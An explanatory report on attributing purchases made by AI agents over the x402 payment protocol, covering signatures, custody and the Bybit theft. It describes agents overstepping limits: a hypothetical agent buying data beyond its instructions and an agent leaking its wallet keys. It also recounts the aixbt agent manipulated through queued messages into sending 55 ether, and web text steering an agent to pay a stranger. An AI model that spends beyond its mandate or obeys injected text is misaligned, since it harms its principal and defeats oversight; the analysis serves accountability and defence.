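# Attributing the actions of autonomous agents in multi-party transactions

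## Who takes part in an agent's transaction, and what has to be attributed?

Attributing the actions of software agents that buy, sell and pay means establishing which agent acted, who runs it and on whose behalf it acted. Merchants have always faced a version of this problem, since a clerk who places an order may not have the employer's permission. Agents make it harder because they deal with one another quickly and across company boundaries, often without anyone reviewing the individual purchase.

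Payment systems for such transactions are recent. In July the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched a body to look after x402, a protocol that lets one program pay another over the web. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase contributed the protocol. The body's 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe.

An agent here is a software system, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions, including signing transactions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, divides an agent into a large language model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and a "scaffold" that gives the model access to tools and services. The agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats.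 Different companies often supply these parts, so there can be more than one reasonable answer to whose agent it is.

### The parties

Suppose a coffee importer uses a purchasing agent to collect market data. The procurement manager has told the agent to spend up to $20 a day on coffee price data. The agent pays $3 for a file of wholesale prices from a data publisher, whose agent quotes prices for the files and sells them.

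The importer is the principal on the buying side because the agent acts on its behalf. It is also the operator, because its staff can start, configure and stop the agent. The publisher is the principal on the selling side, but the operator there is a hosting company it has hired to run its agent. Each side is the other's counterparty. Other companies are also involved that neither buy nor sell the data.

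| Role | What the party does | Buying side | Selling side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Has the agent act on its behalf | Coffee importer | Data publisher |
| Operator | Runs the agent | Coffee importer | Hosting company |
| Model provider | Supplies the AI model | An AI company | The same AI company |
| Wallet provider | Keeps the signing key, or supplies the software that uses it | Custody company | None: the publisher keeps its own key |
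| Payment intermediary | Checks the payment and submits it | None | Facilitator, which the seller chose |

Both agents here run on the same company's model. The company therefore supplies both sides, but the shared model does not show whether the two sides are under common ownership.

Companies combine the roles more freely than the table suggests. Coinbase contributed x402, operates the public facilitator that Cloudflare uses in its developer instructions, and runs the catalogue where sellers list what they offer. Fireblocks, a custody company, offers both a facilitator and a tool that signs on an agent's behalf, according to its *x402 protocol reference*. If one company both signs for the buyer and submits the payment, its logs are the main evidence for both steps, and an outsider has no second set of logs to compare them with.

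Several parties can also share one role. If the importer had hired a vendor to configure the agent but kept the ability to turn it off, both firms would have some of an operator's powers. A contract between them might settle which firm is responsible for the agent, but the publisher would not see it.

How much this matters depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations have agreed on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A firm whose own agents trade among themselves can look up who ran each agent. Members of a marketplace can require anyone who joins to identify themselves. The importer, however, found the publisher on the open web, and the two had not dealt with each other before.

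### Keys, signatures and addresses

The payment in this example moves over a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A person can open an account on Ethereum or a similar network without giving a name, which a bank would require. Software generates a large random number, called the private key, and uses it to calculate a second number, called the public key. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the public key to the private one.

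Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, the private key generates a signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signing leaves the message readable. A valid signature doesn't provide every assurance a verifier needs, so the verifier has to obtain some of them elsewhere.

A wallet address is a public identifier made from a hash of the account's public key, which is a short fixed-length string computed from that key. *Ethereum accounts*, the Ethereum project's reference page, defines the address as the last 20 bytes of the hash, written as 40 characters after the prefix "0x". Creating an account is free and requires no registration, so the importer could have one address or ten thousand. The page describes an ordinary account as "controlled by anyone with the private keys", which could include several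 people or a thief.

Some addresses belong instead to contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. Contracts have no private key, and their code determines what they do. Strictly, a wallet is the application or service through which someone uses an account, not the key or the address. The importer's wallet is a custody company's service. The importer's agent never sees the private key; it sends requests, and the custody company's system signs.

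### A three-dollar purchase, step by step

The importer's purchasing agent sends an ordinary web request for the price file. The publisher's server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", which was defined in the web's rules but unused until x402 adopted it. The reply includes the terms of sale in the format set by the x402 specification. They identify the resource for sale, the blockchain network, the payment token, the amount, the address to pay and the time allowed, which is 60 seconds in the specification's example. The agent accepts an offer of 3,000,000 units of USDC on the Base network. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer keeps it redeemable for a dollar. Its smallest unit is a millionth of a dollar, so the price is $3.

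Next the agent prepares a payment authorisation in the format set out in *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), a draft standard for tokens on Ethereum and compatible networks. The authorisation has six fields: the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which it is valid, and a nonce, a random number that prevents it from being used twice. The custody company signs the authorisation, and the importer's agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached. Commercial tools already automate this process. The one described in Fireblocks' *x402 getting started* detects the 402 reply, obtains a signature through Fireblocks' custody service and repeats the request.

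The publisher's server could check the payment itself, but like many sellers, it leaves the work to a facilitator, which x402's *Facilitator* describes as an optional service that verifies and settles payments on the seller's behalf without holding the money. The facilitator checks that the signature is valid, the payer's address holds enough USDC, the amount is sufficient, the time window is open, and the details match the seller's terms. Finally, it simulates the transfer to check that it would succeed.

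If the result is good, the server prepares the file and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator uses its own blockchain account, a relayer, to submit the authorisation to the USDC contract and pay the network fee. In the reference code by Kim and colleagues, the contract checks the time window and the nonce, recovers the signer's address from the signature, and compares it with the payer's. If the addresses match, the contract marks the nonce as used, logs an event named "AuthorizationUsed" and moves the tokens. The facilitator waits for the network to confirm the transaction. Then the server releases the file with a receipt that gives the transaction's identifier, the network and the payer's address.

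### The record on the blockchain

Anyone can now look up the transaction, but its "from" entry holds the relayer's address, not the buyer's. That address belongs to the facilitator, which works for the seller, so the listed sender is a service provider of the party that received the money.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied x402 payments on Base in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* Before they could count anything, they had to distinguish the relayer that submits a payment, the payer whose key signs it, and the operator who may control many paying and receiving addresses. They found the relayer and the payer in the blockchain's data, which has no entry for the operator. The payer appears in the event that the contract logged and in the token transfer.

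Another reason the sender's address is weak evidence is that the transfer function x402 uses lets any account submit a signed authorisation. Kim and colleagues warn that somebody watching the queue of pending transactions could copy an authorisation and submit it first. The money would still go to the publisher, because the signature covers the payee and the amount, but the "from" entry would hold an outsider's address.

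The request, the 402 reply and the price file travel over the web and never reach the blockchain. Ling and colleagues point out that nothing on a transaction marks it as an x402 payment. The signature covers only the six fields. The message that carries the authorisation also contains the web address of the price file, but the key does not sign that address, so anyone who wants to prove that these three dollars paid for that file also needs the server's logs.

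The record also does not establish that an AI agent took part. Coinbase's *Client / Server Flow* lists human-operated applications, autonomous agents and services acting for others as possible clients, and the protocol treats them alike. A procurement clerk clicking "buy" in an application could have left the same entry as the importer's agent.

### Four questions about the buyer

When the contract accepted the transfer, it confirmed that the key behind the payer's address had signed it. That address is a string of 40 characters, which identifies the key precisely and is easy to check.

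In the example, the custody company could use that key, and so could any program or person with credentials that the company's system accepts. The purchasing agent has such credentials, and an engineer who left the importer last year might still have them if nobody revoked the engineer's access. The signature would be the same whoever used the key.

Even if the importer proves that only its purchasing agent had access to the key, an outsider still needs evidence that the importer runs the agent, because neither the address nor the authorisation has a field for a company's name.

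Attribution also has to establish whether the principal authorised the action. The procurement manager allowed purchases of coffee prices up to $20 a day. If the agent spends the $3 on cocoa prices because it reasons that cocoa and coffee share shipping routes, the purchase falls outside what the manager allowed, even though the right key signed, nobody else had access, and the importer runs the agent. Conversely, a thief with working credentials could buy coffee prices for $3, which is within the manager's limit even though the importer never asked for the purchase. The x402 specification leaves client-side budget management out of its scope, so the $20 limit exists only in whatever system the importer or its custody company uses to enforce it, and the publisher cannot see it in the payment.

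### The same questions about the seller

The importer has as much reason to ask about the publisher, but it has less information to start with. The seller's key signs nothing in this purchase. The 402 reply contains the address to pay, and the core format for that reply has no field for a signature. The importer's agent knows which website sent the terms, but not whether the publisher, the hosting company or an intruder on the server put the address there.

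On the selling side, the first question is who named the receiving address rather than which key signed the payment. The other questions stay the same. Someone controls the key that can spend the three dollars once they arrive, the hosting company runs the selling agent, and the publisher may or may not have allowed that agent to sell this file at this price. If the agent sold data that the publisher had licensed for internal use only, the importer has paid for something the seller had no right to sell.

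Another question is whether the buyer and seller are separate parties. A party that holds both keys can pay itself through x402 and leave a record that looks like a sale. Ling and colleagues classified about 85 percent of the x402 payments they counted on Base as falling within a single address or a linked group of addresses, though such a link does not by itself prove common control.

### Who needs which answer

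The publisher needs little more than an answer to the first question. The facilitator has confirmed that the signature is valid and the money is there, and if something proves wrong later, only one copy of a file is at stake. Coinbase presents it as an advantage that servers don't need to manage client identities. A seller can ask for more information if it has a reason to, as a publisher whose licence forbids resale would. The specification also allows for login systems that give verified users a discount or special access.

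The publisher's bank becomes involved later, when the publisher converts its stablecoins into dollars. Banks must know their customers, and some in the industry want to extend the rule to agents. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies described the requirement at a conference in Macau in September as "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" These are close to the third and fourth questions above. Bian has a commercial interest in the requirement, because Ant Group's payments arm is building a framework for recognising trusted agents with Visa and Mastercard, but banks clearly do need this information. A bank must decide on very many payments, preferably before the money moves. It can tolerate wrongly approving or blocking some of them, as long as such mistakes are rare and it can show its supervisor a sensible procedure.

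An investigator gets involved after the transaction, for example when the importer finds 400 purchases it cannot explain. She starts with the addresses and looks for leads. A link that is only probable can help her decide which custody company or host to ask for logs, but it would not justify an accusation. Ling and colleagues similarly separate grouping addresses from naming the groups. They group addresses by traces on the blockchain, and take each group's name from the web domain under which its receiving address appears in the sellers' catalogue, so the grouping could be correct even if the advertised name is false.

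A court must identify a person or company that it can hold legally responsible, and the standard of proof depends on the case. In common-law countries, a civil claim generally succeeds if the alleged facts are more likely than not to be true, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The harder questions may be about permission rather than technology. If the publisher sues over unpaid cocoa files, the importer may admit that its key signed the order and that it runs the agent, and dispute only whether the agent had permission. The importer holds the evidence on that point, which is in the manager's instructions and the agent's settings.

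## What does a valid signature prove?

The importer in the cocoa dispute concedes very little by admitting that its key signed the order, because a valid signature has no other plausible explanation. Cryptographers have defined exactly what a signature guarantees, but the definition covers little that a publisher, a bank or a court would want to know beyond the use of the key.

### The formal guarantee

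The standard security property for digital signatures is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, or EUF-CMA. It means that nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after obtaining valid signatures on many other messages they chose.

A signature scheme has three algorithms. KeyGen produces a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. Sign takes *sk* and a message and produces a signature. Verify takes *pk*, a message and a signature, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The definition is a game between a challenger and an attacker:

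1. The challenger runs KeyGen, gives *pk* to the attacker and keeps *sk*.
2. The attacker submits messages m₁, …, m_q, one after another, and receives a valid signature on each.
3. The attacker outputs a message m\* and a signature σ\*.

The attacker wins if σ\* is valid for m\* and m\* was not among the messages in step 2. A scheme is EUF-CMA secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

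Pr[ Verify(*pk*, m\*, σ\*) = 1 and m\* ∉ {m₁, …, m_q} ] ≤ negl(λ)

The security parameter λ sets the length of the keys, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. "Existential" means that a valid signature on any new message counts as a forgery, even if the message is gibberish. A publisher holding 400 signed payments from the importer would still be unable to produce a 401st, or to change the $3 in one of them to $30.

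All of this assumes that the key stays with the challenger. An attacker with a copy of *sk* can run Sign and produce signatures identical to the rightful holder's. Requiring several signatures means an attacker needs more keys, but *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) points out that an attacker who holds enough approvers' keys passes any check that counts signatures. The limit on the attacker's computing power also matters. Porechna cites a US executive order of June 2026 that requires the most important federal systems to move by the end of 2031 to signatures that quantum computers cannot break.

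Step 2 lets the attacker have any message signed, and the definition doesn't depend on why the signer signs it. If someone tricks the importer's staff into signing a payment, that payment is one of m₁, …, m_q, so it isn't a forgery. The definition guarantees only that the trick won't give the attacker a valid signature on a message the staff never signed.

### Old messages and second keys

Presenting an old message again, which is called a replay, is not a forgery either, since m\* has to be new. Without further protection, the publisher could submit the importer's $3 authorisation every day until the account was empty.

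Keeping a list of used signatures would not prevent replay with ECDSA, the signature scheme of ordinary Ethereum accounts. An ECDSA signature contains two numbers, r and s, and anyone can replace s with n − s, where n is a public constant, to get a second valid signature on the same message. Some systems therefore reject one of the two forms. The payment standard by Kim and colleagues instead records the payer's address and the nonce, which stay the same even if the signature is altered.

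EUF-CMA also leaves open whether a signature fits only one key. Cryptographers call that property exclusive ownership, and a scheme can be unforgeable without it. In ECDSA, let e be the hash of the message, G a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and R a point on the curve whose horizontal coordinate is r. The mirror image −R has the same horizontal coordinate, so two public keys pass the check:

Q₁ = r⁻¹(sR − eG) and Q₂ = r⁻¹(−sR − eG)

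Ethereum signatures contain two values, r and s, and a third, v, that indicates which of the possible public keys is meant. For any message, software can calculate a public key from a large share of randomly chosen pairs of r and s without using a private key. An address recovered from a signature therefore proves nothing until the verifier compares it with the address it expected.

With some other schemes, such as RSA, an attacker can take a published signature and construct a new key pair under which that signature is also valid, provided that verifiers accept unusual keys. If the publisher signed its price files with RSA, a rival could present the same signature with its own key and claim to be the source. The usual remedy is to include the signer's key or address in the signed message, as the x402 payment does with the payer's address.

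### What the payer signs

The importer's key signs a hash of the payment details and the domain, a group of values that identifies the contract meant to carry out the payment.

| Group | Signed value | In the coffee purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payer | The importer's address |
| Payment | Payee | The address in the publisher's 402 reply |
| Payment | Amount | 3,000,000 units, or $3 |
| Payment | Valid after | The earliest time for the transfer |
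| Payment | Valid before | The latest time for the transfer |
| Payment | Nonce | 32 random bytes |
| Domain | Token name and version | USD Coin, version 2 |
| Domain | Chain ID | The number of the Base network |
| Domain | Contract | The address of the USDC contract on Base |

No value in the table describes the goods. The importer would sign the same kind of message for coffee prices, cocoa prices or a donation. The table also omits the procurement manager's instruction and whatever the agent read before it decided to buy. It does not name the operator, and an operator with ten agents could let all of them pay from one address.

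Because the nonce is random, an investigator who finds 400 purchases on the blockchain also cannot tell whether the key signed other authorisations that nobody has submitted yet. A running count would reveal a missing payment as a gap in the sequence. Kim and colleagues chose random numbers instead so that a payer can have many payments outstanding at once and the network can process them in any order.

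In principle, the nonce could bind a payment to an order. It holds 32 bytes, and Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may reserve the first bytes as an identifier when several functions of a contract accept authorisations. A buyer and seller could agree to use the hash of the order plus a random number. The payment would then commit the key to that order, and either side could later produce the order and show that it matches. But the standard does not define such a scheme, the contract would not check it, and it would still not identify the operator or record the manager's instruction. *ERC-7758* (Kim, Britz and colleagues, 2020), a later text of the standard, has the same six payment fields.

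### Typed messages and domain separation

Some older signing methods give the signer much less to check. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency wallets, compares the methods in common use. In the most primitive method, the user signs an arbitrary string of bytes, which could be a login or a payment. A later method adds a fixed prefix that marks the string as an Ethereum message, but the rest can be just as hard to read. The study links these differences to blind signing, in which people approve content they cannot interpret.

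The payment in the table uses typed messages, a format in which each value has a name and a type. Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans proposed it in *EIP 712* because people care about "complex meaningful messages", not just strings of bytes. A wallet can show the amount as an amount and the payee as an address. The hash also includes the name of the message type, so nobody can pass off a signed cancellation as a signed transfer.

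The domain limits replay across contracts and networks. If the importer signs a payment for the USDC contract on Base, a contract on another network calculates a different hash and the signature fails there. The nonce prevents the same contract from accepting the signature twice, and the time limits stop a seller from holding an authorisation for months before using it.

These protections depend on the code that applies them. *EIP-712 replayable signature in case of fork*, an audit finding by the security firm Zellic, describes a failure in a lending project's code. A blockchain can fork, or split into two networks with the same history. Standard code then recalculates the domain for the new network, but the project had removed that step, so a signature made for one network would have worked on both. Zellic rated the severity high and the likelihood low, and the project fixed the code.

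Even when the code is correct, a typed message only labels the values and does not prove that the payee's address belongs to the publisher. When one of the values is an instruction to another contract, a wallet may display it as a long string of digits that few people can read.

### The Bybit theft

That last weakness played a part in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea and puts the loss at about $1.5 billion. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), a reconstruction for the security firm NCC Group, puts it at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether.

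Bybit kept these funds in a cold wallet, whose signing keys stay offline. The wallet was a contract that required at least three signatures, and Bybit's staff managed it through Safe{Wallet}, a web application from another provider. Safe and investigators at Mandiant found that the attackers got into the application through a Safe developer's laptop, which they had compromised on 4 February (quoted in The Hacker News, *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, 2025). Verichains, one of two firms Bybit engaged, concluded that the attackers replaced one of the application's files on 19 February (reprinted in The Daily Hodl, 2025). Sygnia, the other firm, found that the altered code activated only for Bybit's wallet and one unidentified address (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, 2025).

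The signers were making a routine transfer from the cold wallet to a warm one, and the application almost certainly showed them that transfer. Rivas and colleagues infer this from the altered code, which restored the original details after each signature. They don't know what appeared on the signers' hardware wallets, the small devices that hold the keys. Depending on the model, the device would have displayed the fields of the typed message or prompted for approval without showing them.

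The signers approved a call to a contract that belonged to the attackers. The call used a function named "transfer" with an amount of zero, but instead of moving tokens, it replaced the address of the code that governed Bybit's wallet with the address of the attackers' code. From then on, the attackers could empty the wallet without any further signature from Bybit. An attacker also submitted the transaction, which anyone could do once it had enough signatures.

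Nobody forged the signatures under the definition above, and the wallet's contract correctly accepted them. The blockchain showed that authorised keys had approved a change of code, but not that their holders believed they were approving a transfer. Investigators learned that from copies of the altered file in the signers' browsers and in a public web archive. The attackers restored a clean file two minutes after the theft, so without those copies the signers would have had much less evidence to support their account.

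The parties still disagreed about how much care the signers had taken. Bybit emphasised that the attackers had completely deceived its signers and that investigators had found no breach of its own systems. According to an account in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, however, the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the hardware device. Rivas and colleagues also conclude that the signers approved it blindly, but point out that Bybit had deliberately approved a similar-looking call on 14 January. A careful signer who compared the two might have approved the second as well.

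European payment rules already address part of this problem through dynamic linking, which requires the code that authenticates a payment to be specific to its amount and payee and to become invalid if either changes. The x402 payment has that property. In a sense, Bybit's signatures did too, since they covered every byte of the instruction that enabled the theft. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) compares the theft with dynamic linking and therefore proposes that independent signers work out what the exact bytes would do, without relying on the screen that presented the request.

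### A manipulated agent

Bybit's signers approved a transaction they didn't intend. But an agent that acts on a stranger's text can sign exactly the payment it has decided to make, and in that case a clearer display of the transaction doesn't help.

In March 2025 aixbt, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets on X, sent an outsider about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. Its maintainer, known as rxbt, said on X that an intruder had gained access to the dashboard used to manage the agent and queued messages there. The agent's wallet then made the transfer in the ordinary way.

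The blockchain record could show the paying and receiving addresses, the amount and the time, but not the queued messages, who wrote them, or whether anyone entitled to instruct the agent wanted the payment. The entry would have looked the same if the maintainer had ordered the transfer, or if the agent had sent a generous tip after a public conversation. The dashboard's access logs and the agent's message history could help distinguish these explanations, but the operator normally holds both and has a stake in what they contain. In the Bybit case, outside investigators could at least compare the signers' machines with a web archive that neither party ran.

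The same difficulty would arise with a three-dollar purchase. If text on a website leads the importer's agent to pay a stranger, the payment lacks only the manager's permission, as the cocoa purchase did. To tell whether the agent was manipulated or reasoned badly on its own, the importer would have to keep a record of what the agent read as well as what it did, preferably one the agent could not edit.

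The formal definition allows a chosen-message attack, in which the attacker can obtain a signature on any message they choose. That is an extreme assumption for a careful human signer, but less extreme for an agent that reads text from strangers all day and can request signatures without asking anyone. The definition still holds for such an agent, but it guarantees only that the attacker cannot get valid signatures on messages other than those the agent can be induced to sign.

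### Can a signer disown a signature?

These gaps matter most when a signer denies responsibility, because signatures are supposed to settle such disputes. NIST's signature standard describes non-repudiation as using a signature to show a third party that the claimed signatory produced it, which makes it hard for the signatory to later deny having done so.

There is a good commercial case for holding signers to payments signed with their keys. The publisher releases its file as soon as the payment settles and cannot take it back. If the importer could recover its money by claiming that someone had misused the key, dishonest buyers would make the same claim, and sellers would have to investigate every customer before a three-dollar sale. The importer also chose the agent and the custody company, and it can restrict access or revoke an engineer's credentials, whereas the publisher sees only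 an address.

A signer who wants to escape an old obligation could leak the private key on purpose and then argue that anybody might have signed. A blockchain weakens that argument by showing that the payment came before the leak, so the signer would have to show that someone else had access to the key earlier.

The opposing argument is that non-repudiation is only as strong as the evidence about who controlled the key. Under EUF-CMA, a valid signature rules out people who lacked access to the key, but it doesn't show which of those with access signed. In the coffee purchase, they include the custody company, the purchasing agent and perhaps the former engineer. Ling and colleagues describe the signer of an x402 payment as the party that consented to the transfer. That shorthand works for counting payments, but in a dispute over a stolen credential, the parties disagree about whether there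 was consent.

Some recent designs explicitly rely on signing keys staying secret. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes an audit system for groups of robots and software agents in which every message carries its author's signature. It assumes that nobody ever steals a signing key, "so certified authorship equals conduct". If an insider signs a harmful command with a valid key, the system attributes the command to that insider, which Du and Chen call the desired outcome.

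That result is reasonable for a malicious insider. Stating the assumption openly is also useful, because a court or an insurer can then ask for evidence about the keys before relying on the verdict. One of the system's main guarantees is that it never finds a rule-following agent culpable, since a finding requires a breach in that agent's own certified messages. If a thief had the agent's key, the thief's messages would pass as the agent's own, and the guarantee would no longer protect the agent.

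## Who can use an agent's key?

Du and Chen assume that nobody steals a signing key. This is more reasonable for some keys than for others, depending on custody, meaning where the key is kept and who can use it to sign. An agent can use a key without having a copy of it, as the importer's purchasing agent does every time it sends a request to the custody company.

Someone investigating 400 unexplained purchases needs a list of everyone who could have caused the agent's key to sign them. That list is usually longer than the list of people who held the key.

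| Arrangement | Who can cause a signature | Evidence of who did | What rotation or recovery changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key on the agent's machine | The agent, the operator's administrators, the hosting company, anyone with a backup, an intruder | The machine's logs, which an administrator can edit | A new key means a new address, and the old key still works |
| Key at a wallet company | Anyone whose credentials the company accepts, staff who set its rules or restore lost access, an intruder | The company's logs of requests and approvals | The address stays the same while the people with credentials change |
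| Key split among several parties | Any group of members that reaches the threshold, or a thief with that many shares | The members' own logs | Members can renew their shares or hand over to others at the same address |
| Contract wallet with several signers | Enough of the signers, a thief with enough of their keys, anyone able to change the contract's code | The approving addresses, on the blockchain | The blockchain records each change of signer |
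| Contract wallet with a session key | Whoever has the session key, within its limits, and the wallet's owners | The address of the key that signed, on the blockchain | The owners can cancel the session key and keep the wallet's address |
| Key generated inside a TEE | The program in the TEE, whoever can influence or update it, anyone who defeats the hardware | An attestation of the program, and any logs it exports | A backup or a planned release can give a person the key |

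### One machine or one company

In the simplest arrangement, the agent's software reads the private key from a file and signs payments itself. If the importer ran its agent this way on a rented server, its administrators, the hosting company and anyone able to restore a backup could copy the key. The original would stay in place, so the importer might not notice. The server could log which program opened the file, but it would not log a payment that someone signed elsewhere with a copy.

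The agent can also give the key away. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that an experimental agent called Owockibot leaked the keys to its hot wallet, which is a wallet whose keys are kept on an internet-connected machine. The creators of Gitcoin, a funding platform for software projects, had given the agent a treasury and internet access, and they ended the experiment five days after the leak. This account is second-hand but plausible, because an agent that can read its key as text can include it in a message to a stranger. After a leak, the operator can no longer prove that its agent made a particular payment.

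Attribution remains difficult after the operator replaces the key. A new key brings a new address, so the operator has to move the money, and an investigator has to connect two histories. The transfer is weak evidence that the same party controls both addresses, since a thief emptying the account would leave a similar entry. The old key can also still produce valid signatures, and nothing in a signature proves when it was made.

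At a wallet company, a customer's credentials can change without the key moving. Porechna describes a common setup that keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. A rule engine checks each approver's signature on the proposed transaction, and the device then signs with its master key. The blockchain receives only the master key's signature, so anyone who wants to know who approved a payment has to ask the company. The company's answer is reliable only if the rule engine counted approvals correctly, and an employee who can change the engine's rules may be able to get a payment signed without any approver.

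The custody company's logs would identify the credential behind each of the importer's 400 purchases. But if the purchasing agent and the engineer who left last year shared a credential, the logs would not show which of them made each purchase. Separate credentials would have been easy for the importer to set up. The logs also need to record when each credential was valid, because the blockchain doesn't show when the engineer's access was revoked.

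Account recovery can let other people use the key. If the importer loses its credentials, the company's support staff will presumably restore access after an identity check, and an impostor who passes the check can then make payments. Some companies also keep many customers' money at one address, which misleads anyone who assumes that each address belongs to one customer.

### Splitting the key

Threshold signing removes the single copy. Any *t* of *n* members can sign together, while a smaller group can neither sign nor learn the key. The arithmetic behind it, Shamir secret sharing, works with small numbers too. Suppose the key is 10 and any two of three members should be able to use it. The setup chooses a random slope, here 4, and gives the members the values of the line 10 + 4x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 14, 18 and 22. Two points determine a line, so any pair can calculate its value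 at x = 0:

- Members 1 and 2: 2 × 14 − 18 = 10
- Members 1 and 3: (3 × 14 − 22) ÷ 2 = 10
- Members 2 and 3: 3 × 18 − 2 × 22 = 10

A line can be drawn from a single member's point to any possible key, so one member alone learns nothing about the key. For a threshold of *t*, the line becomes a curve of degree *t* − 1. Real systems use numbers of about 77 digits, with arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit. Their members never reassemble the key, but each calculates a partial result from its share, and these results are combined into a signature.

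Every pair signs with the same underlying key, so the signature verifies under the same public key whichever pair produced it, and nothing in it identifies them. To the publisher, it would look like one person's signature. This is convenient for the importer because the signature works with ordinary accounts and keeps the company's approval rules private. In a dispute, however, all three members could deny having taken part, and the signature could not show which two were lying.

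Porechna separates who approved an operation from whether enough parties approved it, two questions that a threshold signature combines. The finished signature shows an outsider only that enough parties approved. To be identifiable, each member has to add its own signature. In Porechna's design, every approving member signs an envelope that contains its member number, a value tied to the operation and its contribution to a joint "seal". The seal proves that enough members used their secret shares, and the envelopes show whose keys were used to approve. A thief with enough signing keys still can't produce the seal without the shares. Members of an ordinary threshold scheme could get some of the same benefit by signing the messages they exchange and keeping them for an auditor to read later, without making them public.

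Members can also renew their shares without changing the key. They add a second random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 5x, and the shares become 19, 28 and 37. The new shares still give the key, since 2 × 19 − 28 = 10. A thief who has member 1's old share and steals member 2's new one gets 2 × 14 − 28 = 0, which is not the key. Porechna points out that with separate signing keys, a leaked key stays compromised until the group replaces it.

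Renewal makes attribution harder. A group can use a similar procedure to pass control to entirely new members without changing the address, so an investigator needs the membership list for the day of the payment. Even that list may be incomplete, because two former members who kept the old shares 14 and 18 could still combine them to get 10 and sign a payment today.

### Several signers and temporary keys

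A contract wallet like Bybit's counts signatures on the blockchain, and each signer has a separate key. Suppose the importer's wallet required signatures from any two of its finance director, its procurement manager and its agent. Anyone could look up which two addresses had approved a payment, but the publisher would have to learn from the importer whose addresses they were. Replacing a signer also requires a blockchain transaction, so an investigator can work out which signers were listed on any date.

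This record is only as reliable as the contract's code, which Bybit's attackers replaced. One person could also control more than one of the addresses. Someone might hold all three keys, or the finance director might have left a key with the assistant who also keeps the manager's.

Requiring the manager to approve every three-dollar purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Some contract wallets therefore accept session keys, which are temporary keys that can authorize only certain transactions. The importer could register a session key for its agent that expires on Friday and allows payments only to the publisher, up to $20 a day. The agent would sign with this key, and the contract would reject any transaction outside these limits. If every agent had its own session key, the blockchain would also show which agent's key was used for each payment, and the importer could cancel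 one key without changing the wallet's address or affecting the other agents.

A thief who copied the session key from the agent's machine could still spend $20 a day with the publisher, and the payments would look like the agent's. The contract also can't check whether a payment is for coffee prices or cocoa prices.

Contract wallets don't work with every payment method. The original version of the payment standard by Kim and colleagues requires a signature made with the payer's private key, and a contract has no private key. Some tokens solve this by calling the contract to check whether the signature is valid. The contract's rules, and anyone who can change them, then determine what counts as the payer's signature.

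### A key that no person holds

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep code and secrets from the machine's owner. A program inside a TEE can generate a private key and never release it. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the program. If the program puts its wallet address into the statement, the publisher can connect that address to published source code and read the conditions under which the code will sign. Hardware research from 2025 and 2026 implies that an attestation is weak evidence when someone has both physical access to the machine and a motive to forge one.

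In October 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for Ethereum transactions, used a trusted execution environment (TEE) to try to give an agent called TEE_HEE exclusive control of its wallet and X account. Operators of earlier agents could post under an agent's name without anyone noticing. Nous Research argued that an operator's promise to forget the password would not help, because nobody could check it.

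The wallet was the easy part, since the program generated the key inside the TEE and never passed it to any outside service. The X account already had a password that people knew, so the program had to take the account over:

1. The developers gave the program the login for an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed its password to one generated in the TEE.
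2. The program logged in to X, changed that password too, linked the X account to the email account and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. The program obtained an access token, which let it read and post through X's interface for software.

Immediately after the password change on X, the TEE produced an attestation containing the X account's name, a hash of the whole virtual machine, details of the hardware configuration and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel, the processor's manufacturer. Anyone could build the published code and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. The virtual machine had no administrator login.

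People could still interfere in several ways. The developers could turn off the machine, as Nous Research acknowledged. The language model ran outside the TEE, and the agent reached it through a service, OpenRouter, which the developers trusted to carry out the queries faithfully. Someone who altered the model's replies at OpenRouter could have dictated the agent's posts without the password. X and the email provider also controlled their own systems.

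The program was also supposed to print the account credentials to a log after seven days, so that an administrator could recover the account or pass it to another agent. The attestation's signature would still verify after that, even though a person might have the password. Someone who checked the signature without reading the source code would not know about the release.

The evidence about how the experiment ended is poor. The fullest account is *Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, an anonymous post promoting a rival agent and its token. According to the post, an outsider created a token named after TEE_HEE and sent 5 percent of the supply to the agent's wallet. The price rose, the developers called the token a scam, and the price crashed. Someone then reported the agent's account, X suspended it for six days, and the experiment ended. The post doesn't mention whether the program released the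 credentials. *TEE.CEO*, an undated description of another agent, says that agent runs "alongside tee_hee_he", so the program may have continued after the suspension.

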